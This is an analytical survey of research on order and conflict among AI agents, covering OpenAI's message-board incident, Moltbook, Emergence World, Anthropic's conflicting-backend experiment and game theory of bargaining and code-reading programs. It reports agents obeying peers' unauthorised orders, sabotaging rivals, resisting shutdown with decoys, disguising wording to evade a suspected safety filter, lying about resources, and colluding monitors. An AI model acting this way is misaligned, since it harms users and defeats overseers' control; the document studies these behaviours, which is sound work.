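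Experiments by Slocum and colleagues support the same conclusion. Most of the models rarely asked other agents for help, but requests became much more common when the instructions said that the model had been trained to collaborate with other agents. Such an instruction is only a rough substitute for real training, and the other agents were simulated, with planted notes suggesting that they had useful files. In a related test, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in 2 per cent of cases, while its successor GLM 5.3 did so in 92 per cent and often shared what it had found. An agent has to pay attention to its peers before it can form beliefs about them, and models evidently differ greatly in how much attention they pay.

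Some agents may have treated messages from peers as instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code and paused. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first responded "GO authorization arrived!" and continued. Orders from peers on the board came as text, like most of the instructions a language model receives in training. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with, and it is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

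Fellow feeling has the weakest support of the four explanations. Agents wrote that helping was "altruistic" and that withholding a discovery might be unfair. But they learned these words from human text, and training in collaboration would produce much the same behaviour whether or not they felt anything like sympathy. The transcripts show that agents gave the good of the group as a reason, but not whether it caused their behaviour.

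Instructions from developers also mattered. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This favours the institutional explanation of order, although the comparison changes both the rules and what agents believe is allowed.

### The board as a social order

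*The Hermon Moment* argues that the order the agents improvised came to have authority over them. They created conventions, roles and commitments through many small exchanges, and later treated them as reasons to act or not to act. The essay calls this self-transcendence, and calls the resulting entity "the Board" to distinguish it from the software that stored the messages. Its main example is KAM1196A's reasoning that "We should obey collective".

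The essay's claim is only about structure, which is its answer to the objection that it turns a list of messages into a person. A queue also consists only of people, yet it constrains each of them. The essay acknowledges that the Board falls short of a group agent such as a company, because it had no stable membership, no single way of making decisions and nobody who could answer for it. No agent ever proposed founding a collective, but the essay argues that none needed to, just as theories of the social contract do not require that anyone actually signed one.

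A harder problem is that AI analysts picked the quoted exchanges out of an enormous record, and the essay leaves open how typical they are. The analysts may have favoured cases where an agent obeyed a HOLD, since these make better stories than cases where an agent never noticed it. There is no count of how often agents obeyed.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, offer an explanation that relies much less on the group. They draw on the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people improvise when a society presses them towards a goal but blocks the legitimate ways of reaching it. An agent with an impossible task is in a similar position, and Lemieux and Abouzeid find the same sequence of goal, blocked route and improvised route in all three groups of incidents they studied. They say an agent "believed" something only when it appears in the agent's written reasoning,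 and they do not claim to have tested the theory. They recommend giving agents feasible goals and an approved way to stop.

The concentration of unsolvable tasks on the board fits this account well. But a blocked goal does not explain why D waited for a veto before restoring a file, or why conventions outlasted the agents that made them. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven identified as the main coordinators of the break-in. The investigators could not establish why. Traffic fell sharply, but after 13 July a later set of agents found the board and began signing their messages the way the earlier ones had.

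## Moltbook and Emergence World: what two publicised agent societies showed

The agents on OpenAI's message board had a test to pass, and most of what they organised was aimed at passing it. Members of Moltbook, a social network that opened to AI agents in late January 2026, had no common task. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that had founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and debated whether they were conscious.

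Moltbook works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic forums. People can take part only through an agent. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built the site with the help of his own agent, and five days after he began, it claimed 1.5 million members. The agents typically ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act through its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality in one file. Moltbook supplies another, which contains instructions to check the site every four hours or more and suggestions for what to post about.

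Moltbook's membership figure meant little. Ning Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found the site's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. The lack of protection also let anyone post as any agent.

### Religion and government by keyword count

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days. A keyword search of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy, 74,138 of conflict and 19,988 of religion. The paper concludes that the agents spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

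A keyword count measures what agents wrote about, not whether any of them obeyed a rule or kept a bargain. The most famous of the institutions, Crustafarianism, a religion with a lobster god and five tenets, had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Nearly half of all forums went quiet within an hour of their creation.

Zhang and colleagues call this gap an illusion of sociality. About 89 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and no exchange went more than four levels deep. Only 4.1 per cent of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents shared any beliefs or were reproducing patterns from their training data.

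Votes are no better a guide to what agents approved of. The top post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, far more than the 27,269 agents in the data set, and one agent had published working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. The three posts ranked below it came from accounts called SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li found that these three and a fourth account wrote 32 per cent of all comments on the site, nearly all of them on one day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four.

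### Looking for humans in the timing of posts

An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, which become less regular if its owner also tells it to post at other times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.5. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-prompted. Of the accounts with at least three posts, Li classified 26.5 per cent as autonomous, 36.8 per cent as human-prompted and the rest as unclear. About 65 per cent of all accounts had posted too little to classify.

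Li then looked up which account had first posted matching keywords for each of six viral stories. The stories about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with accounts in the human-prompted range. The anti-human manifestos began with an account that could not be clearly classified. The stories about secret languages and agents' talk of "my human" began with accounts that had posted too little to classify. Moltbook had suggested in its own file that agents share something they had helped their human with, so the phrase "my human" probably came from the site.

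Li calls the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven", but three out of six is too few to support that. No story began with an account that looked autonomous, but only four of the originators could be classified, and four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one 29 per cent of the time. The earliest keyword match also may not be the post that started a story. For example, the supposed origin of the consciousness story was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

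An interruption can also look like human involvement under this measure. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so if somebody switches the computer off for a day, an agent might have four gaps of 4 hours and one of 28, which gives it a score above 1.

This weakness affects Li's best-known check. At the start of February the site went offline for about 44 hours because of the security hole, and every owner then had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as independent confirmation, since people at their keyboards would return first. But Li describes calculating the rhythm from all of an account's posts and doesn't mention excluding the shutdown. If it was included, an agent that posted ten times at exact four-hour intervals before the shutdown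 and ten times after it would score about 1.5, so the shutdown itself could account for part of the result.

Other signs of human involvement don't rely on this measure. Zhang and colleagues found that posting followed the working day in North America and Europe, although agents don't sleep. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.14 per cent of all posts after the restart. People clearly did a lot of steering on Moltbook, but nobody knows how much of the content they were responsible for.

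Even a perfect measure of posting rhythm would detect only when an owner intervened. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners' files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners give their agents much more freedom than others do. If an owner writes a lobster prophet into the personality file and then leaves the agent alone, it will preach every four hours and its regular rhythm will make it look autonomous.

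### Whether the agents changed one another

If order among agents comes from what they see of each other, agents on a social network should affect one another's behaviour. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for this influence in Moltbook's first weeks.

The researchers first tested whether votes influenced what agents wrote. They took ten of an agent's posts, picked out the best and worst rated, and checked whether its next ten posts were closer in meaning or wording to the best rated. Shuffling the votes at random gave almost identical results. They then compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Its writing moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. When the researchers asked on the site which members were influential, the agents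 gave no common answer and often named accounts that did not exist.

Agents had good reason to ignore votes that were so easy to fake. The result about comments is more surprising, because the agents on OpenAI's wiki readily copied the page in front of them. Memory may explain the difference. The wiki study measured what an agent wrote while it was looking at other agents' text, whereas Li, Li and Zhou measured what it wrote on later visits, when that text may have left its context window. An agent can imitate text it sees without being influenced by it later. On this evidence, the premise that agents form expectations mostly from what others put in view holds while they are reading, and agents on Moltbook had little reason to remember what they read.

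*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using 13.5 million posts and comments collected up to mid-June. Among 30,076 agents that posted regularly, each agent's output became less varied over the weeks, and the agents became slightly more alike. Peer influence could explain this, but a model that keeps writing from the same personality file will also repeat itself. Some agents stayed original. In interviews and a survey, their owners described giving them unusual material, and something new when they became repetitive. People may therefore have been responsible for much of the variety as well as much of the spectacle.

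Moltbook's overall statistics are quite similar to those of human forums. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and colleagues, 2026) examined over 4 million posts and found that a few agents do most of the posting, a few posts get most of the attention, and interest fades with time. Unlike on human forums, upvotes grow more slowly than the size of the discussion. Simple copying rules reproduced similar inequalities on the wiki, so such patterns are weak evidence of a society.

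Agents also showed little sign of working together. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) searched 60,045 technical threads for sustained discussions among at least three agents and found 164. The results of these discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than those of comparable single-agent threads. They warn that the scores may have been lower because agents gathered around harder problems. Half of the score also depends on whether a thread contains code and tests, which a useful discussion may not need.

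Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes an internal post by a Meta vice president, who valued the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Agents were still posting on the site in mid-June.

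### Five simulated towns

On Moltbook, nobody could control who was prompting whom. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulation by the company Emergence AI, had no owners or other people taking part. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same map, rules and roles. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on a single model, a different one for each town. In the fifth, they ran on a mixture of those four models.

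The agents could talk, write blogs, hold votes and use more than 120 tools, including tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings down, though all three acts were illegal. Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by persuading the others at regular meetings that it had achieved something. A proposal became law if 70 per cent voted for it.

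| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes per 100 actions | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | Moderate, with real dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | None |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | About 1.4 | The most active and most divided |

The Grok agents began fighting within hours, and all of them were dead within a week. The GPT-5-mini agents also died, but with almost no violence. An agent could die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the others, and these agents never voted, so they must have run out of energy. The Gemini agents all survived, although they kept committing crimes to the end.

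The Claude agents were peaceful but not especially honest. Akkil and colleagues had a model flag possible lies, then checked each one against the record of every agent's credits. In 18 confirmed cases, a Claude agent told others it had no credits left and needed help when it still had some. The Gemini town had three such cases, though the flagging model was also a Gemini model and may have missed some.

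The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution and had no crime, which makes it the obvious candidate for a working society, but it is less clear whether its laws had any effect. Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether agents obeyed the articles they passed, and if nobody in a town ever tries to steal, we can't tell whether its law against theft works.

### Peaceful agents among violent ones

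The most widely applicable claim in *Emergence World* is that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift. Their main example is Kade, a Claude agent that committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

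Those three violations, all committed by Kade in one quarrel, were the only ones by Claude agents in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Kade did not obviously adopt its neighbours' norms, since it never burned anything and stole only from the agent that had attacked it. It may have been just as ready to retaliate in the Claude town, where nobody provoked it. Akkil and colleagues take the episode to illustrate how a model's conduct shifts with the norms around it, but one agent's quarrel is weak evidence for that.

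Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived among themselves but 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours restrained them. That fits how the trouble in the Grok town started, when one agent punched another and the victim hit back at once. An agent may strike first if it expects to be hit, and calmer neighbours give it less reason to expect that.

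The comparison is loose, though, because the three Grok agents in the mixed town had only three of the ten roles, and the Grok town's figure comes from a short period in which everyone was dying. Comparing the same three roles in both towns over the same days would be fairer.

Mixing models also did not average out their behaviour. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, and seven of its ten residents died. This is suggestive evidence at best for the belief claim. The model, prompt and rules stayed the same while the neighbours changed, but violent neighbours also take an agent's credits and burn its house, so a change in its behaviour may not be due to its beliefs alone.

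### What a few runs can show

The designers chose the rules and wrote the characters, which makes it hard to read the table as a ranking of models or a forecast of how societies of agents will turn out. The agent called the conflict mediator had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations, on the grounds that complacency was the enemy. The intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can". The designers told every agent that it could restore its influence by asserting dominance, including by punching, and immediately afterwards that violence was criminal.

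The first recorded fight in the Grok town was between those two characters. When the mediator hit back, it shouted about punching the complacency out, which comes almost directly from its role description. The agent was doing roughly what its prompt asked, so it is hard to call that a breakdown of social order. The crime figures may mostly measure how each model handles conflicting instructions.

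Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several" times but report only one run of each. To save money, they used cheaper models than the developers' flagships, and they did not test whether the flagships would behave differently. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. For example, they give the number of fires Flora started as 28 in one place and 56 in another.

Their reply is partly a concession. They say they make no claims about how models rank, and that the results illustrate what such a simulation can reveal. They add that each town's general character was the same in every run, though the numbers varied. All five towns also had the same prompts, so a provocative prompt cannot by itself explain why Claude agents wrote laws where Grok agents threw punches. The models differed under those conditions, but calmer roles might have produced five quiet towns or ranked them differently.

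### Telling social order from an imitation of it

Project Sid raised the same problem in 2024. The company Altera placed up to a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft, where over a few hours they took up different occupations and spread Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion. It spread from agents that the researchers had made its priests. Language models are trained on many stories about founding towns and churches, so when agents in a new world write a constitution, an observer cannot tell from the text alone whether they need one or are continuing a familiar story.

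A religion started by an agent's owner would still be an institution among agents if they kept it going without the owner's help. People often start human institutions deliberately too. An observer needs to know whether anything now depends on the religion.

One way to test whether agents are imitating human writing is to give them a task that no existing story covers. Nothing in human writing suggests that a group should settle on the letter M, so imitation was a poor explanation when agents in the naming game did so. Imitation is much harder to rule out for Crustafarianism, since even its name resembles Pastafarianism.

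Researchers can also test whether agents respond to each other by removing the other agents and seeing whether anything changes. Li, Li and Zhou did this statistically, by replacing the post an agent had commented on with a random one, and found no difference. In a simulated town, researchers could go further and replace nine of the ten residents with recordings from another run. If the tenth agent still made the same speeches and cast the same votes, it was not responding to the others.

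Records, where they exist, also help show whether what agents describe in conversation actually happened. Survivors in Emergence World's mixed town voted to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, and the agents wrote a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never existed. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records of all five towns confirm only two completed deals, and in one of those the recipient returned the money.

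AI Village is a harsher test because its agents act on the real internet, where results such as donations don't depend on how confidently the agents discuss them, and where outsiders can object. The nonprofit Sage has run it since April 2025, giving a handful of agents from different developers their own computers, a group chat and a series of goals. Early on, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity, and they later organised an event in a San Francisco park that about two dozen people attended. In December 2025, when the goal was to perform acts of kindness, an agent sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email, and he responded with public fury. Because Sage chooses the goals, the village is better evidence of whether agents can carry out a joint project than of whether they would start one.

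The hardest test of a rule is whether agents still follow it when they would gain by breaking it. On OpenAI's message board, an agent that could have restored a missing file immediately instead announced its plan and waited to see whether anyone would veto it, which delayed its work. Emergence World could run a similar test by giving a hungry agent in the Claude town a chance to steal unseen, once under the town's laws and once with those laws repealed. If the agent did not steal either time, its restraint came from the model rather than from the 32 new articles.

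## Agents with incompatible instructions, and why costly conflicts happen

Some residents of Emergence World fought partly because their prompts encouraged it. In August 2026, Anthropic got agents to fight by giving them ordinary programming jobs that could not all succeed. It put three copies of the same model on separate virtual machines and asked each to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of a program that runs on a server. One agent had to convert it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 groups per model and watched each group for four hours.

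With every model, the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage one another, disabling each other's accounts, writing scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguising their code as another agent's. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the other two agents' access. It recognised that this might harm "real colleagues", but the alternative seemed to be "an infinite deploy war".

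Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

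The 98 per cent includes some runs in which one agent locked the others out and later let them back in. Perhaps an agent finds it easier to negotiate once no other agent can lock it out. Anthropic thinks that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

### Hostile rivals or other orders

Agents often made peace after realising that the others were not hostile but had conflicting orders. They apologised in notes saved with the code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly".

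This supports the claim that order depends on what agents believe about each other. The model and the incompatible tasks stayed the same throughout a run, while the agents' view of their rivals changed. But Anthropic did not control that view, and an agent that became willing to talk for some other reason would also have learned about the others' instructions. A better test would tell half of the groups at the start that other agents had conflicting instructions, then compare their behavior with that of the other half. Differences between models are weaker evidence, because Mythos 5 differs from Sonnet 4.6 in many ways and Anthropic may have trained it to cooperate.

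A false belief also played a part in an unplanned fight that Anthropic describes in its system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and faulty software sometimes started several of them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many of them shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, sometimes by launching decoys. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them because of certain keywords, so they disguised their vocabulary. An agent that blames a filter for its shutdowns would see no reason to seek a truce with other agents.

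The same model almost always reached a truce in the experiment, so the 98 per cent figure cannot predict how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere. The experiment also did not measure how common such fights are. Anthropic found only this one in the internal use it monitored. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers deliberately assigned conflicting tasks and gave the agents full administrative control, a combination it considers rare in normal use.

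### What the users lost

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament comparing the application's performance in each language, and the winner would take over the backend. In one run, the Rust agent proposed this because it expected to win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing measures that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned what their users had asked for.

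*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents' deal dropped two of the three users' requests. That judgement of the tournament is a little too harsh. The backend could end up in only one language, so two users would have been disappointed anyway, and a tournament does less damage than sabotage. The main problem is that the agents decided which users would lose, using a test that one agent favoured because it expected to win. The agents that stopped and asked for a human left this decision to people.

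The losers' graciousness is also worrying because agents on OpenAI's message board risked their own tasks when their peers asked them to. According to Anderson, developers want agents to stick to their assigned goals when a group pulls them elsewhere, but an agent that does so too eagerly may take extreme action against anyone in its way. Anderson expects that as training pushes agents harder, increasingly subtle mistakes will cause conflicts, even between agents that are supposed to cooperate.

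### Why parties fight when a deal would be better

War is wasteful, so both sides would do better to agree on a division that reflects their chances of winning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that a settlement both sides prefer to war exists under very broad conditions, and asked what keeps rational states from reaching one. He found essentially two answers. States may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal.

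To see how private information causes a fight, suppose A and B want a prize worth 100. They can divide it, or fight for all of it at a cost of 10 each. If both think they are equally likely to win, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Each will accept any share of 40 or more, so they can agree on any split that gives A between 40 and 60.

Now suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. A expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a fight, and B expects 60 − 10 = 50. A deal would have to give them at least 110 in total, but there is only 100 to divide, so no deal can satisfy both. Their true chances cannot add up to 1.3, so at least one of them is too optimistic.

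For two sides that care only about their own expected gains, a deal exists when

p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ (c_A + c_B) / V

Here p_A and p_B are each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, c_A and c_B are the costs of fighting, and V is the value of the prize. The left side of the inequality measures their combined over-optimism. In the example it is 0.3, which exceeds the 0.2 on the right. When fighting costs less, a smaller error is enough to rule out a deal. If fighting cost only 1 each, a combined over-optimism of 0.03 would be enough. This could matter for software agents, which can sometimes lock out a rival with a single command.

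Disagreement alone does not explain the fight, because A and B could show each other their evidence. But each has a reason to bluff. Suppose A's chance of winning is really 0.5, but it convinces B that it is 0.7. B then expects only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from fighting, so A can get as much as 80 instead of at most 60. B knows that A would gain from this lie, so it has reason to doubt A even when A is telling the truth.

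An agent can also lose an advantage by proving that it has one. For example, it could show that it can break into a rival's system by naming the flaw it would use, but the rival would then repair the flaw.

The agents in Anthropic's experiment had a simpler problem. They misjudged each other's motives more than their own chances of winning, and none had an obvious reason to hide its instructions. An agent could have left the others a note explaining which language its user wanted. Fearon's theory is about rational parties that have already considered such easy solutions, whereas Anthropic found that agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the goals of others. An agent that learns to ask a rival what it wants will avoid many fights of this kind, but asking will not prevent the conflicts that Fearon describes.

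### When both sides are right about the odds

Fights can happen even if both sides' beliefs are accurate. Suppose there are three periods, each with a prize of 100. In any period, either side can start a fight, in which each side loses 10 and the winner gets all the remaining prizes. A has a 0.5 chance of winning a fight in the first period but only a 0.1 chance after that, perhaps because B is about to get a much better model. Both sides know all of this.

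If A fights now, it expects 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole first prize, which is 100. After that, B needs to give A only as much as A could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10. A therefore attacks now, because the best peace it can count on is worth only 110.

In the second period B expects 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from fighting, so it would never let A have more than 30 of the remaining 200. Even if A bargained well enough to get all 30, its total would be 130, which is less than 140.

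Both sides would gain from a treaty they could trust. For example, B could let A have the first prize and 45 of the remaining 200. A would get 145 and B would get 155, while a fight now gives each 140. But once A is weak, B can get 170 by fighting and 155 by keeping the treaty. A can foresee this, so it can't rely on B's promise, even if B makes it sincerely.

This happens only if the shift in power is large. If A's chance fell only to 0.3, A could still get 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 by fighting in the second period. Peace would be worth up to 150 to A, so A would have no reason to attack. Similar reasoning appears in arguments about peace between humans and AIs, because AIs may keep becoming more powerful.

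The example is a serious problem for the view that order among agents depends on how they form beliefs. A attacks because of what it believes about B, but that belief is correct, so better information would not prevent the war. A more trusting A would keep the peace but end up with 110 and regret it, so the remedy has to change what B can commit to.

### Whether advanced AIs would avoid these fights

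*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers conflicts between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems that can do most of what people can do. One reason for hope is that AGIs may be much better than states at proving what they know and at binding themselves to agreements. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton), from the same series, describes AGIs that let their rivals inspect copies of them. Two AGIs could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the three-period example, A and B could hand the last two prizes to such a successor, which would give A its 45 even if B no longer wanted to.

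Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI could gain from changing its own goals to become trustworthy, if others could at least partly observe those goals. B could make itself care about keeping its promise, and A would no longer need to attack. But an agent that wants to make threats could use the same ability to make itself care about carrying them out. Clifton likewise warns that making commitments somewhat more credible could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging agents to commit to threats more often.

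Agents may also be able to share sensitive information safely. Suppose A's strength depends on a secret technology. A could reveal it only if B has already bound itself not to exploit it and to settle the matter by a lottery that reflects A's real chance of winning. Or each side could copy itself, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. According to Clifton, agents that can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an equilibrium available that wastes nothing. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

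Clifton gives three reasons why even AGIs might not manage this. An agent that takes the time to make itself readable may fall behind its rivals. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or build reliable successors. And some agents may be so complex that others can find out how willing they are to fight only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power.

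Agents can still end up fighting even if they can prove everything and bind themselves perfectly. Suppose A irrevocably commits to fighting unless it gets 55 of the 100, expecting B to give way, and B does the same at the same time. Their demands add up to 110, so they fight, and each expects to get 40. This happens because each had to commit before knowing what the other would do. Clifton suggests that agents could add a fallback, such as another round of bargaining if their original demands clash, but this helps only if they add it before they commit.

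This kind of conflict depends on what each side believes about the other. If A had expected B to insist on 55, it would have done better to demand only 45, which is more than the 40 it expects from a fight. Stronger commitments make a mistaken belief more damaging, because neither side can back down when it discovers that their demands are incompatible.

Some agents may also want to fight. Clifton calls such goals conflict-prone preferences, and spite is one example. Take the single prize again, with equal chances, and suppose each side subtracts half of what the other gets from its own payoff. The expected value of a fight is then 40 − 20 = 20 for each side. A now accepts a share x only if x − (100 − x)/2 is at least 20, so it insists on about 47, where it used to accept 40. The range of shares for A that both sides accept shrinks from 40–60 to about 47–53, so a smaller mistake about the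 odds is enough to start a fight. Clifton thinks training could produce spite if it rewards agents for beating each other, because an agent could then raise its relative score by harming its rivals.

### Programs that read one another's code

If each agent could read the other's source code, neither would have to trust what the other says. Game theorists have studied this idea since Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

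This can change the outcome even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The two agents with shared software tests get 3 each if both maintain the tests and 2 each if both shirk. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's solution, a program called CliqueBot that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If both agents submit CliqueBot, they cooperate and get 3 each. If one submits anything else, CliqueBot shirks, and the agent that switched gets at most 2.

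CliqueBot is too strict to be practical, because it refuses to cooperate with a program that does the same thing in slightly different code. A more flexible program called DupocBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and shirks if it finds none within a set length. Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The programs can therefore prove that if X is provable, then X is true. The logician Martin Löb proved that any statement with this property is itself provable. So X has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

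These programs seem to solve the commitment problem only because a player cannot change its program after submitting it. In the three-period example, A could read B's code today and confirm that it pays A 45 later, but that would not help if B could replace the code once A was weak. Readable code therefore also needs something that stops its owner from rewriting it.

Transparency also doesn't guarantee cooperation, even where it makes cooperation possible. Two programs that always shirk are still in equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. Two programs that each demand 55 out of 100 will fight, even though anyone can read both demands.

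Reading code well is also hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Analysing that code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament let programs safely simulate their opponents.

Language models may make this easier. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had models write programs that read and respond to each other's code, and found that the models developed sophisticated ways of doing so. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of another player's program. But an approximate reading doesn't prove how a program will behave, so someone could write one that looks more cooperative than it is.

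Language-model agents are much harder to read than these programs, because a model consists of billions of numbers and its behaviour also depends on its prompt. Anthropic's three agents ran on the same model but had different instructions, so they would not have counted as identical under a rule as strict as CliqueBot's.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied partial transparency, in which a program receives only a probability for each program the other player might have submitted. If these probabilities don't depend on the other player's actual program, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma again. If they identify that program with certainty, the programs can cooperate as before. Between these extremes, experiments showed that more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulations where successful programs become more common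 over time.

This supports the belief claim fairly directly, at least for simple programs, because the payoffs stayed the same and only what the players could know about each other changed. Duclaux and colleagues, however, use the cooperation in these experiments to represent collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Suppose one model reviews another's work and each would gain by reporting the other, but both would be better off if neither did. A developer that makes the models more transparent to each other in the hope of preventing conflict may also make it easier for them to agree to stay silent.

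## Agents competing for a scarce resource

The agents in Anthropic's backend experiment fought because they had different instructions. Agents can also interfere with one another because they are too alike, even if none of them intends harm.

Suppose 30 agents each decide, without communicating, whether to use a service with room for 10. An agent benefits from using it only if there is room. If all the agents run on the same model and read the same forecast, they are likely to reach the same conclusion, so either all 30 use the service or none do. If each agent instead uses it with probability 1/3, independently of the others, the average number of users is 30 × 1/3 = 10, and the standard deviation is √(30 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 2.6. The number of users is then usually between 7 and 13. This is much better than 30 or none, although more than 10 agents still try to use the service about 42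 per cent of the time.

The economist Brian Arthur illustrated this kind of problem in 1994 with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. Physicists later simplified it into the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win.

A public forecast can make itself wrong in such games. If the forecast is 10 or fewer, all 30 identical agents come, and if it is more than 10, they all stay away, so any forecast turns out wrong. A forecast of 10 can come true only if the agents respond to it differently or at random.

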